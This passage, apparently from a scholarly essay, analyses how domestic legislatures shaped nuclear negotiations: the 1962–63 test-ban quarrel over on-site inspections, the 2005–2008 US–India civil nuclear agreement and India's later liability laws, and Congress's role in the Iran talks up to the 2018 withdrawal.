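| 15 July 1963 | None, for a ban that exempted underground tests | None; offer withdrawn again |

The American demand fell from at least 12 inspections to seven within a few months. Better instruments justified some of the drop, but a Soviet negotiator could reasonably conclude that science did not determine the number and that it might fall further. The Soviet figure had no technical basis. Semyon Tsarapkin, who represented the Soviet Union at Geneva, said that two or three inspections fully met the American wish for a deterrent. Dean thought that inspectors with so small a quota would always hold some back to avoid running out, so three inspections would really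 mean one.

### The offer of December 1962

Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. He said he understood from the Americans that Kennedy could not persuade the Senate to ratify a ban without a minimum number of inspections. If that was the only difficulty, he was ready to accept two or three inspections a year and three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. He also believed that Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, that two to four inspections would be acceptable.

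A negotiator with tied hands hopes for this response. The Soviet Union had accepted that the Senate could refuse a treaty, and had given up a position it had defended for a year. But Khrushchev had accepted only that the Senate needed some inspections, and he had his own view of how many there should be.

Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied on 28 December that Dean had mentioned only "a number between eight and ten". He had hoped the Soviet Union would answer that reduction with one of its own. He also wrote that inspections were essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress" but because a reliable agreement depended on them. This was honest, and it also protected his bargaining position. If the Senate had been the only reason for inspections, Khrushchev could have asked what would satisfy the senators and offered no more than that.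 But it also left Khrushchev facing a second American objection after he had made a concession to satisfy the first.

Foster met Tsarapkin and Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, ten times that January. At the meeting on 22 January, Tsarapkin described the offer of two or three inspections as an attempt "to overcome US internal difficulties". He said his government opposed even a single inspection in principle and had named the figure as a basis for agreement, not for bargaining. Foster called the gap narrow and spoke of an unknown number "x" on which the two sides might agree, but Tsarapkin answered that for the Soviet side there was no "x".

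Both governments had by then published the leaders' letters, and Foster worried that this had changed the talks. Each leader's figure was now public, so neither could have changed his without retreating in front of his own supporters. On 31 January Fedorenko ended the private meetings and moved the dispute to the Geneva conference. According to a briefing note in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, American officials thought that Moscow still wanted a ban and was trying to get better terms by letting other delegations press the United States.

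### What Dean and Wiesner had told the Russians

The argument over Dean's words concerns two conversations in New York. Foster gave the American version at Geneva on 1 March 1963, recorded in the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11*. On 30 October 1962, Dean told Kuznetsov that the United States had in mind "a small number" of inspections, without naming a figure. On 7 November he said something like eight to ten. After that meeting a Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, checked the figures by repeating "eight to ten" to Dean's colleague Alexander Akalovsky, who confirmed it.

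If Akalovsky's account is right, the Soviet Union knew the American figure six weeks before Khrushchev made his offer. But Foster admitted there might have been a misunderstanding, and the American accounts do not quite match. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) wrote that Kuznetsov had himself asked about two or three inspections in October, and had read out a memorandum from Khrushchev with the same figures in November. Dean said he had replied "emphatically no" the first time. Foster told the conference that the Soviet position on 7 November still excluded any inspection.

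The accounts may conflict because the proposals differed in one respect. Dean described the inspections Kuznetsov mentioned as "invitational", which would let the Soviet government decide whether to admit the inspectors. An American official could reasonably have recorded that as no inspection. Dean also wrote his account more than three months later, when he had a reputation to defend. The Soviet version changed too. Khrushchev had written of two to four inspections, and Kuznetsov later told the Geneva conference that Dean had accepted three.

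Dean was deliberately vague before November. Until Moscow accepted the principle of inspection, he wrote, "there was no point in discussing numbers and we did not". Kennedy had been equally vague in an earlier *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, where he said that unmanned stations would still need the support of "a modest number of on-site inspections". A Soviet official who heard "small" and "modest" and remembered that his government had offered three inspections in 1960 could easily have thought that three would be enough.

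Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, may have strengthened that impression when he talked to a Soviet scientist, Yevgeny Fedorov, that autumn. As Americans involved in the talks later described it, Wiesner suggested that Moscow go back to its old offer of a few inspections. The United States would then lower its own figure, and the two leaders could settle on a number in between. If Fedorov's superiors heard only that a low offer would open the way to a treaty, they could have thought the United States would accept that offer as it stood.

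On 11 April 1963 Kennedy told Khrushchev privately, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that he feared "an honest misunderstanding". He said his senior representatives had all assured him that they had never indicated they would accept the Soviet number of inspections, but that he respected Khrushchev's representatives too. Four days later his officials told the ambassador in Moscow to say, if asked, that the United States had never intended to give the impression that two to four inspections would be enough. They denied only the intention, which left open the possibility that someone had given that impression.

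### Khrushchev's complaint to Norman Cousins

Khrushchev gave his own account on 12 April to Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review* and co-chair of a private committee campaigning for a test ban. According to Cousins's memoir, *The Improbable Triumvirate* (1972), Khrushchev said he had told his Council of Ministers that they could have a treaty if they agreed to three inspections. He told them he thought inspections were technically unnecessary, but the American Congress had convinced itself that it needed them, and the president could not get a treaty through the Senate without them. The ministers asked if he was sure, he said yes, and they agreed.

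Then the Americans asked for eight inspections. Khrushchev told Cousins that this had made him look foolish and would not happen again. He complained that foreigners took him for a dictator who could do as he liked, but that he had to persuade people too.

Khrushchev was describing a two-level game in which his own colleagues were the ratifiers. Putnam doubted that a dictator could convincingly claim to be under this kind of pressure, and Khrushchev had a motive to exaggerate it, since he was arguing that he could go no higher than three inspections. Cousins's memoir is one man's recollection, published nine years later. But Tsarapkin had explained the offer similarly in January, three months before the conversation, so Khrushchev probably did not invent the explanation for Cousins.

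His complaint also shows that the Senate argument had worked better in Moscow than the Americans realised. Khrushchev had used it to win over his own ministers. Once he had told them that three inspections would secure a treaty, asking them for seven meant admitting that he had misjudged the Americans. A claimed domestic constraint can therefore bind the foreign leader who believes it, if he repeats it at home to justify a concession.

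No senator told Khrushchev in 1962 how many inspections would be enough, whereas Carter later sent Senator Byrd to Bonn to make his limits on oil prices clear. Dean might have asked some senators, but they could hardly have answered reliably before they knew how the inspections would work.

### The Senate's real position

The Senate never voted on a full ban, so nobody knows how many inspections it would have required. But most of the evidence suggests that the Senate would have been harder to satisfy than Khrushchev supposed. During the previous Congress, a Senate subcommittee had called Foster and Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to testify on the administration's test-ban policy, according to the U.S. Senate hearing record. After the January talks, the Federation of American Scientists reported in its newsletter that their immediate result was "intensive Congressional debate"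 on the administration's proposals. Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, attacked the American concessions in a speech in February. Another subcommittee, under Senator John Stennis, spent the spring hearing military witnesses who had doubts about a full ban.

Critics thought the administration was demanding too few inspections. Each time it lowered the number, a deal with Moscow became easier to reach, but a two-thirds vote in the Senate became harder to win. Seven inspections may already have been fewer than the Senate would have accepted, and some senators would not have accepted any number.

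The Soviet delegation read the same debates differently. On 1 April, the Polish and Soviet delegates at Geneva cited reports of discussions in the Senate. At a later meeting, another speaker said those reports helped explain why the negotiations had produced nothing (United Nations, 1963). According to the Schelling conjecture, evidence that the Senate would be hard to satisfy should have strengthened an American negotiator's position. Soviet allies instead used it to argue that the Western governments did not want a treaty, and a foreign government that concludes no concession will be enough has no reason to make one.

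The executive branch was divided as well. The State Department's *February 1963*, a list of documents, includes a paper that John McCone, the director of central intelligence, drafted to rebut the arms control agency's case for a ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed a full ban on the administration's terms. Besides the number of inspections, they objected that a full ban would stop American weapons development that depended on tests. A president who told Moscow that the Senate was the obstacle was leaving out the opposition of his own advisers, who would have been among the first witnesses at any Senate hearing.

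### From seven inspections to none

Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, tried again in April. Their joint letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), noted that the West had come down from about twenty inspections to seven, and said that the gap between seven and three "should not be impossible to resolve". It mentioned an idea from the neutral countries at Geneva for a quota covering several years, which would let the inspecting side use more inspections in a suspicious year and fewer in a quiet one. Such a quota would also have let both sides abandon their published yearly figures without seeming to give in. The State Department told reporters that numbers had not come up when the ambassadors delivered the letter, according to The Press' *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963).

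On 27 May Dodd and Hubert Humphrey, a Minnesota Democrat and the Senate's best-known supporter of arms control, introduced a resolution with 32 other senators. It urged the administration to offer the Soviet Union a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water, which needed no inspectors because each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory. The 34 sponsors were enough to block a treaty, but Humphrey and some of the others wanted a full ban. With both Dodd and Humphrey behind the limited ban, though, the administration could see that it would pass.

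Dodd and Humphrey had announced what they would accept rather than what they would reject, and their terms were close to what the Soviet government could also accept. Kennedy still said in a speech on 10 June that the coming talks in Moscow would aim at a comprehensive treaty, and he promised that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere.

Khrushchev received the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, in the Kremlin on 15 July. He withdrew his offer of two or three inspections and said he would allow none. Harriman reported that there was "obviously no use arguing point", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The two envoys recorded that their governments preferred a full ban but would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The three governments initialled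 the narrower treaty ten days later and signed it on 5 August.

The treaty still needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that the government adopt four safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better means of detecting Soviet violations. Kennedy accepted them and confirmed his commitments in a letter to the Senate's leaders. According to the debate in the Congressional Record, reproduced in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), all but one of the witnesses before the committee believed the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the 66 it needed.

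Like Carter and Obama after him, Kennedy made concessions at home to win ratification. He promised to test vigorously underground, the one environment the treaty had left open, and that promise made a full ban less likely. The United States went on testing underground until 1992.

### How much the quarrel over numbers cost

The main argument for blaming the quarrel is that the figures were close. Splitting the difference between three and seven inspections would have given five, and Khrushchev had shown that he could persuade his ministers to accept inspection. If the Americans had said clearly in October 1962 that the Senate would need, say, six, he might have asked his ministers for six, or dropped the idea before staking his judgement on it. His anger seems to have been genuine, and he withdrew the offer.

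The dispute went beyond the number of inspections. The Soviet side wanted to fix the quota first and discuss everything else later. The Western governments first wanted to know how inspectors would reach a site, who would choose it and how large an area they could search, because a quota would be of little use if the host could obstruct the inspections. Foster asked about these procedures in January and got no reply. The two sides also disagreed about how many automatic stations the Soviet Union would host. The Americans had proposed ten and the Soviet Union would accept three, though by April Kennedy and Macmillan thought that gap was fairly narrow.

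Khrushchev had other reasons to choose a partial ban. Harriman thought he mainly wanted to isolate China, which would refuse to join. Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* also records that Khrushchev opened the July meeting by discussing the burden of military spending. Neither isolating China nor reducing that burden required foreign inspections of Soviet territory, which he had always disliked.

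*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein 1966), based on the negotiating records and interviews with participants, describes a lasting conflict on the American side between the wish to control nuclear weapons and the belief that security depended on developing them. The partial treaty satisfied both, but a full ban would have forced a choice, and its strongest opponents were the people whose support Kennedy would have needed in the Senate.

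The quarrel probably lost the two governments their best chance of agreeing on a number of inspections. Even if they had agreed, it seems doubtful that the Senate would have approved the treaty. Kennedy won 80 votes for a ban that allowed underground testing, after promising the Joint Chiefs more of it. A ban that also covered underground tests, with five or seven inspections, would have needed 66 of those votes without that promise.

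## The India–United States nuclear agreement, 2005–2008

When the United States and India negotiated over civilian nuclear trade between 2005 and 2008, both governments faced critics in their legislatures and cited them in the talks, whereas Khrushchev had no elected legislature that could vote down a test-ban treaty. India got its way on most of the disputed terms, but in 2010 its Parliament passed a liability law that deterred foreign reactor companies for years, including the American ones that had hoped to gain from the deal.

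### What each government wanted

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device built partly with American and Canadian imports meant for peaceful use. The United States responded by organising the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow common rules on nuclear exports, and a few years later it stopped its own exports to India. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and has never signed the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to build such weapons. American law and the group's rules therefore blocked most nuclear trade with India.

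On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts material to weapons. It would also continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. Bush would ask Congress to change the law and press other suppliers to change their rules. India wanted foreign reactors and, more urgently, uranium, because it could not mine enough of its own. The United States wanted more of India's nuclear industry under safeguards, some leverage over future tests, and India as a partner in Asia.

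Both houses of Congress had to vote twice, by ordinary majorities, first to permit an exception for India and then to approve the finished text. India's Parliament had no vote on the agreement, as Boese noted in *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Advances* (2007). But Singh led a minority government that relied on Communist and other Left parties, and the lower house could remove him. The Left thought the deal would tie India to Washington. The main opposition, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), thought it would restrict India's weapons, and some senior nuclear scientists feared for their research.

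The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry analysed the negotiation as a two-level game in *The US-India Nuclear Agreement* (2014) and concluded that domestic politics slowed the deal considerably and then limited its scope. Levine (2015), a former Senate staff member who had worked on the legislation, reviewed the book in *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide* and doubted that the theory added much to the history.

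### Singh's red lines and the Hyde Act

Singh committed himself early, telling Parliament on 29 July 2005 that India's strategic policies and assets would stay outside any talks with foreigners and that his government would allow no shortage of material for its weapons. Levine thinks the statement left Singh little room to compromise and forced the United States to move towards his position on many points. Many Americans could not tell whether Singh was speaking for domestic reasons or to improve his bargaining position. Levine also thinks Mistry makes a strong case that domestic politics prevented Singh from making further concessions.

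By August 2006 the House of Representatives had passed a bill permitting the trade, and a Senate committee had approved another. Both contained conditions that India disliked. On 17 August Singh answered a debate in the upper house of Parliament with a list of what he would refuse, which appears in the Embassy of India's *Excerpts from Prime Minister's reply to discussion in Rajya Sabha* (2006). He would not accept

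- any limit on cooperation across the whole fuel cycle, including reprocessing;
- safeguards on Indian plants before other countries had lifted their restrictions;
- a yearly certificate from the American president that India was behaving well;
- a halt to producing material for bombs;
- any mention of a nuclear test in the bilateral agreement as a condition of cooperation.

Singh said India would "draw the necessary conclusions" if the American law or the suppliers' new rules went further than the two governments had agreed. He added that he had told Bush the same in July, and that Bush had assured him he did not intend to shift the goalposts.

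These limits were much clearer than the "small number" of inspections that Arthur Dean had mentioned to the Russians in 1962, and Singh's opponents at home could also check whether he kept to them. Purkayastha (2006) wrote in *The Indo-US Nuclear Deal*, an article in a Communist party weekly, that Parliament had set the limits of what India could accept. In December, the opposition member Arun Shourie reminded the upper house that the prime minister had set lines beyond which India would not go (Rajya Sabha, 2006). Singh could no longer retreat without visibly breaking a promise.

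Congress set its own limits in the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006*, known as the Hyde Act. It let the president exempt India from the rule that a buyer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear plants, but only after he determined that seven conditions had been met. These included a credible plan for separating civilian from military plants, a safeguards agreement ready for signature, and a decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group to permit the trade. The exemption would lapse if India tested a nuclear device. The act allowed exports of equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel only to a few kinds of multinational or proliferation-resistant projects.

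The Hyde Act became law in December 2006, seven months before the negotiators finished the bilateral agreement. American officials therefore had what Schelling recommended, a public law that limited what they could concede. But many of the Act's demands, such as winning India's help in isolating Iran and limiting India's reserves of reactor fuel, were only statements of policy. In his *Statement on Signing the Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act* (2006), Bush declared that signing the Act did not mean he had adopted them. Indian negotiators could see from this which of Congress's wishes the president was prepared to ignore.

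Congress dropped the annual certification that Singh had rejected. The Senate draft would have required the president to certify that India was keeping its commitments, while the final Act required an annual report that could instead describe any breaches. Singh's speech may have helped, but the Bush administration was also lobbying Congress on India's behalf. Levine points out that Mistry could count the meetings between lobbyists and legislators but could not establish which of them changed legislators' minds.

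### The disputed terms

India announced which of its reactors were civilian and which were military in March 2006, when Bush visited Delhi. It classed 14 of its 22 power reactors, working or under construction, as civilian. Six of those 14 were already under safeguards or due to be, so the agreement added eight. India kept the remaining eight for military use and reserved the right to classify any future reactor as military, and the United States accepted both terms. Singh's 2005 promise to prevent a shortage of bomb material helps explain these terms, since he could hardly have kept it with every reactor under safeguards.

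India also made a concession by accepting permanent safeguards on its civilian plants. In return, it secured a right to take "corrective measures", which neither government explained, if foreign fuel stopped arriving. The order of steps let both sides keep their positions. The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement in August 2008, as the Hyde Act required, but the agreement took effect only in May 2009, after the trade restrictions had ended.

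The United States conceded fully on breeder reactors. A breeder can produce more bomb-usable material than it consumes, and India needs breeders for its long-term plan to run its power stations on thorium. India left both its test breeder and a larger prototype outside safeguards. Domestic pressure on this issue came mainly from the nuclear establishment. In August 2006 Singh promised Parliament that breeder research would remain autonomous, and he invited the scientists who had criticised the deal to meet him. India had already settled the exemption in March, so his speech could only have protected it. The prototype first sustained a chain reaction in April 2026, according to Rediff's *India eyes 30 GW private nuclear capacity by 2047* (2026).

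Reprocessing extracts plutonium that can be used in bombs from used reactor fuel. American policy was to give advance permission to reprocess fuel of American origin only to Japan and Euratom, the European nuclear community. India's negotiators insisted on the same right, as World Nuclear News' *123 Agreement could see IAEA-controlled reprocessing* (2007) reported, and the United States granted it. In exchange, India agreed to build a new reprocessing plant under safeguards and to settle detailed procedures before using it. The two governments signed those procedures in July 2010.

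India gained less on equipment for reprocessing and enrichment. Singh had demanded cooperation on the complete fuel cycle, including technology, but the agreement left transfers of such technology to a possible future amendment, and the Hyde Act's restrictions on them stayed in force. The US negotiators could consent to reprocessing because Congress had not forbidden it, but conceding the equipment would have broken a binding law.

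India's concern about fuel supply dated from the 1970s, when the United States stopped supplying its Tarapur reactors after the 1974 test. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) records Washington's promise to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to cover a disruption over the lifetime of the reactors. If supplies still failed, the two governments would convene friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. The Hyde Act had advised the United States not to encourage other countries to replace American exports if they stopped, but that advice was non-binding and the administration did not follow it. Representative Edward Markey complained that the reserve would make any cut-off ineffective. But Bush had already promised this support in March 2006, so Congress was trying to reverse a presidential commitment.

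The hardest term to settle was what would follow a nuclear test by India, because each legislature wanted something the other would not accept. American law ends nuclear exports to a country in India's legal position if it tests, although the president can waive the cut-off and Congress can overrule him. Singh had told Parliament that the agreement must not mention a test. The negotiators left the word out and agreed that each country would carry out the deal according to its own laws. Either side could end the agreement with a year's notice and ask for its materials back, but it would have to consult the other first and pay the materials' market value.

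Singh could then tell Parliament that India remained free to conduct nuclear tests. Nicholas Burns, the chief American negotiator, could say that American law gave the president the right to end cooperation if India tested. Neither side had conceded the point, and both legislatures got a text they could accept. But a test could still lead to a dispute, because the United States might cut off fuel while India claimed the promised help in replacing it. The text covers "any disruption" and does not exclude one that India has caused.

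### The confidence vote, the suppliers and Congress

The Left parties rejected the finished agreement in August 2007. Dawn's *Singh is lying on nuclear deal says BJP* described the government as effectively in a minority on the issue, since both the BJP and the Left were opposed. Their opposition held up the safeguards agreement and the steps that had to follow it. Singh tried several times to find other support and failed.

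In July 2008 Singh won over the Samajwadi Party, which was strong in the state of Uttar Pradesh, and decided to go ahead with the agreement. The Left withdrew its support, and on 22 July the government survived a confidence vote in the lower house by 275 to 256. According to Levine, the Samajwadi Party's reasons had little to do with nuclear policy, since it needed the help of Singh's Congress Party in state elections. To make the switch easier for the party's Shia Muslim voters to accept, the government stated that India would keep close relations with Iran. Kennedy and Carter had won Senate votes in exchange for American military spending, but part of what Singh offered conflicted with American policy, because isolating Iran was one of the Hyde Act's aims.

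Singh faced a real domestic constraint while the two governments were settling the terms, although an American negotiator could later doubt this because Singh found a new majority once he needed one. That majority did not exist in 2006 or 2007, and even with it he came within 20 votes of losing office.

The next decision fell to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 members acted by consensus. Some were reluctant to make an exception for a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

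The exemption allowed other countries to sell to India whatever Congress did, and France signed its own agreement on 30 September, before the United States had signed. Rejection would have kept American companies out of the market without restoring the embargo, so the win-set in Congress was larger than before. Congress had helped to bring this about, because the Hyde Act required the suppliers to decide first.

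Bush sent the agreement to Congress on 10 September. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, the law normally required at least 30 days of consultation followed by hearings, but Congress waived the procedure. The House approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 on 27 September, and the Senate by 86 to 13 on 1 October. It took effect on 6 December.

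### Leverage or strategic interest?

American interest in India could explain the concessions even if the Indian Parliament had no influence on them. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Nuclear Agreement with India* argued at the time that the agreement would strengthen the United States in Asia through partnership with a large democracy on China's border. Burns said that Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had taken the "big idea" to Delhi in the spring of 2005. Harsh Pant, in a book summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, also stresses strategic considerations.

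The order of events supports this view. Bush made the biggest American concession, offering India nuclear trade while it kept its weapons, on 18 July 2005, before Singh had announced any red lines. According to Mistry, a handful of senior officials prepared the offer and kept it from the rest of the bureaucracy. Levine concludes that a government intensely committed to one outcome may have to give up most of its other aims. He also sees little sign that worry about Congress limited Bush's choices, and asks whether congressional support was ever in real doubt. The 2006 votes suggest there was little doubt. The House passed its bill by 359 to 68, according to the Congressional Research Service's comparison of the two bills, *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation*.

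Strategic interest explains well why the United States was willing to make concessions, but it explains less well which terms India won. India succeeded on breeders, reprocessing consent and fuel assurances, where American law was only advisory or left the president free to decide. It did not get enrichment and reprocessing equipment or escape the legal consequences of a nuclear test, where the law was binding. The Hyde Act's binding provisions therefore limited the text of the agreement, even with a president eager to conclude it. He made almost no use of the act's other provisions as leverage, and his signing statement made them harder to use that way.

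The effect of India's Parliament is harder to isolate. A prime minister with a secure majority would probably also have protected the weapons programme and the breeders. The BJP, which had ordered the 1998 tests, attacked the deal as too soft, so a change of government would not have offered Washington better terms. Singh's weak position did make it believable that he would let the deal fail rather than cross his published limits, and this threat gave him leverage because Washington badly wanted the deal. The case fits Tarar's finding that the more tightly constrained side gains the advantage, since Singh was a few votes from defeat while Bush faced a friendly Congress. But American eagerness would also have pushed the terms in India's favour.

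### The liability law of 2010

American companies expected to build reactors in India. On the day Bush sent the agreement to Congress, India's foreign secretary wrote that India intended to negotiate with American firms over reactors at two or more sites, with a capacity of at least 10,000 megawatts. He made any contract depend on acceptable commercial terms.

The obstacle turned out to be accident liability. International practice places it on the plant's operator, so that a company selling a reactor does not face claims decades later. The Hyde Act had made it American policy to bring India into a convention based on that rule. In August 2010 both houses of India's Parliament passed the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, which gave operators a broad right to recover compensation from their suppliers. India signed the convention two months later, but many observers thought the law was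 incompatible with it.

Singh's government could no longer deliver what its foreign secretary had described. In November 2011 Singh told President Obama that India would address specific American grievances within the 2010 liability law, which ruled out the change suppliers wanted most. By June 2012 American companies had still not begun nuclear trade with India, and Westinghouse had agreed only to negotiate a contract for preliminary work. Burns, who had negotiated the agreement, wrote in 2014 that the liability law had "scuttled" it.

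This was close to involuntary defection, although India broke no term of the 2008 agreement, which did not cover liability. Washington had accepted terms that suited the Indian Parliament and then depended on Parliament, which by then had a newly elected lower house, for the commercial benefits. The agreement gave the United States no remedy when Parliament chose differently. The United States still gained a closer relationship with India, including larger arms sales, in return for its concessions.

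Protests were an obstacle in addition to liability. Kumar (2026), in *Can the Shanti Act kickstart India's nuclear renaissance?*, writes that at least six projects were announced in the first wave of foreign agreements and that protests soon began. In January 2015 the two governments announced an insurance pool to cover suppliers' risk, and GIC Re, an Indian state reinsurer, took part (Gonmei, 2015). Japan signed its own nuclear agreement with India in 2016, but its companies also stayed away.

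### The 2025 law and what followed

In December 2025 Parliament replaced the liability law and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act, or SHANTI Act. Suppliers are now liable only if they accept liability in a contract. Private companies may build and run reactors, previously a state monopoly, though Acuity Law's *SHANTI ACT, 2025* (2026) explains that foreign investors must work through companies incorporated in India. The government presented the Act as part of its plan to raise nuclear capacity from about 9 gigawatts to 100 by 2047. American officials had asked for a change in the liability rules for 15 years, but India's energy target seems the more direct reason for the timing.

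The Department of Atomic Energy published draft rules on 14 August 2026 and invited comments until 4 September. Under the rules, a foreign reactor design could be licensed only if the regulator in its home country had approved it and a reactor of that design was already operating abroad, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026). The second condition could exclude designs that nobody has built yet. The US-India Strategic Partnership Forum, an American business group, prepared a joint industry response, according to The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026).

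In October 2026 Ajit Kumar Mohanty, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, said that private companies were still assessing reactor technologies, fuel, land and possible partners. He expected a couple of them to be running reactors in five years. Later that month the law firm King, Stubb & Kasiva cautioned in *Small Modular Reactors In India* (2026) that commercial projects still depended on final rules and individual approvals. On 13 November Jiji Press reported in *Little Progress Seen in Japan's Nuclear Plant Exports to India* that there had been no concrete progress on Japanese exports, ten years after Japan signed its agreement and almost a year after India removed the liability rule that had discouraged suppliers.

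## The Iran nuclear negotiations since 2013

Iran's parliament, the Majlis, cannot remove the Supreme Leader, the cleric who has the final say on the country's nuclear programme, the way India's lower house could have removed Prime Minister Singh over his nuclear agreement. Iranian officials have still told foreign governments that a law at home limits what they can offer. President Obama spent much of the negotiation trying to keep Congress out of it, whereas Carter had used the Senate as leverage with Panama.

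The dispute was about Iran's enrichment of uranium, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and a weapon needs about 90 per cent. By 2013 Iran was enriching to 20 per cent, and Congress had passed sanctions that cut Iran's oil sales and kept its banks out of much of world finance. The United States negotiated with Iran alongside Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia.

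### Sanctions bills and a letter from 47 senators

In November 2013 the governments reached an interim agreement. Iran stopped enriching to 20 per cent and received limited relief from sanctions. Obama's negotiators also promised that the administration would impose no new nuclear sanctions, but this wording left Congress free to impose them.

In December 2013 Senators Robert Menendez, a Democrat, and Mark Kirk, a Republican, introduced a bill that would impose more sanctions if Iran broke the interim agreement or the talks failed. They wanted Iran to dismantle the equipment it could use to make bomb fuel. Mohammad Javad Zarif, the Iranian foreign minister, said that new sanctions would kill the deal, and members of Iran's parliament introduced their own bill, which would order uranium enrichment to 60 per cent if Congress passed the sanctions. The American bill gained 59 sponsors, but Obama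 promised to veto it and the Senate never voted on it.

A negotiator following Schelling's advice might have told the Iranians that he could not hold Congress back unless they conceded more. Obama instead showed that he could hold it back by threatening to veto the sanctions bill, though he kept some of the pressure on Iran by saying that he would be the first to ask for more sanctions if the talks failed. Iran eventually agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. This was far short of dismantling, and the sanctions already in force probably did more than the bill to bring it about.

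On 9 March 2015, with the talks close to an outline agreement, 47 Republican senators wrote directly to Iran's leaders. They warned, according to the text published by Senator Tom Cotton's office in *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter to the Leaders*, that the next president could revoke an agreement that Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen", and that a future Congress could change its terms. Cotton, who organised the letter, said that he wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon and that Congress would not accept a deal it had not approved.

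The Republican senators' 2015 letter to Iran's leaders attacked the value of Obama's promises. It differed from a tied-hands claim, which identifies the terms that would pass, because the senators named no number of centrifuges and no form of inspection that would have won their votes. Iran therefore had nothing to concede to them, and it had a new reason to ask Obama for more, since his promises now looked less reliable. Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, refused to sign, saying he was trying to get 67 or more senators behind something that would affect the outcome.

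Iranian officials did not treat the letter as a limit on what they could obtain. The Iran Primer's *GOP Letter and Responses* quotes Zarif calling it "mostly a propaganda ploy" and arguing that a government may not use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking an international commitment. He added that five other countries would take part in the agreement and the United Nations Security Council would endorse it. Ali Khamenei, then the Supreme Leader, cited the letter as evidence of American bad faith. The outline agreement followed on 2 April, and nothing in the Iranian replies suggests that the letter improved its terms for Washington.

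### The review law and the vote that never came

Congress passed Corker's bill, the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015*, in May. It required the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days, whether or not the agreement was legally binding. The president could not ease sanctions that Congress had imposed while it reviewed the text, or afterward if it passed a resolution of disapproval. If Congress did nothing, he could ease them once the review ended. The Senate passed the bill by 98 votes to 1, with only Cotton opposed.

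A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, but under the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015, the nuclear agreement could survive with the support of 34 senators. Opponents needed 60 senators to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, and then two-thirds of both houses to override the president's veto. Iran's negotiators could work this out, so Obama could hardly tell them that Congress would reject a slightly softer deal.

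Under the law, Congress had 30 days to review an agreement, or 60 if the president sent it between 10 July and 7 September, probably to allow for the August recess, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran*. A longer review gave opponents more time to organise, so the July deadline put more pressure on Obama's side than on Iran's, much as the December 1993 deadline had hurt American trade negotiators. The governments missed the July deadline by a few days and announced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on 14 July.

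The plan was a political commitment, which needs no ratification. Obama's press secretary, Josh Earnest, had defended this choice in March by comparing it with the arrangement under which Syria gave up its chemical weapons, which Congress had not voted on. In July, Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that it had become impossible to get a treaty through the Senate. Obama did not need new legislation either, because the sanctions laws let a president waive many of their provisions. A political commitment suited Iran less well, though Zarif could point to the Security Council's endorsement of the plan on 20 July, before Congress had voted.

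Some senators argued in a resolution, *SRES 251*, that the review period had never begun because Obama had not sent Congress the entire agreement, and that the plan could override the sanctions laws only as a treaty or through new legislation. The main attempt to block the plan failed on 10 September, when 58 senators, including four Democrats, voted to end debate on the resolution of disapproval, two votes too few. Obama did not have to use his veto, and the plan went ahead although a majority of the Senate opposed it.

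### The withdrawal of 2018

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the agreement, a step that needed no vote in Congress. The review law required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that suspending sanctions served vital American interests. Trump had declined to do so in October 2017, which allowed Congress to restore the sanctions under a fast procedure. Congress had opposed the agreement in 2015, but it let the deadline for using that procedure pass.

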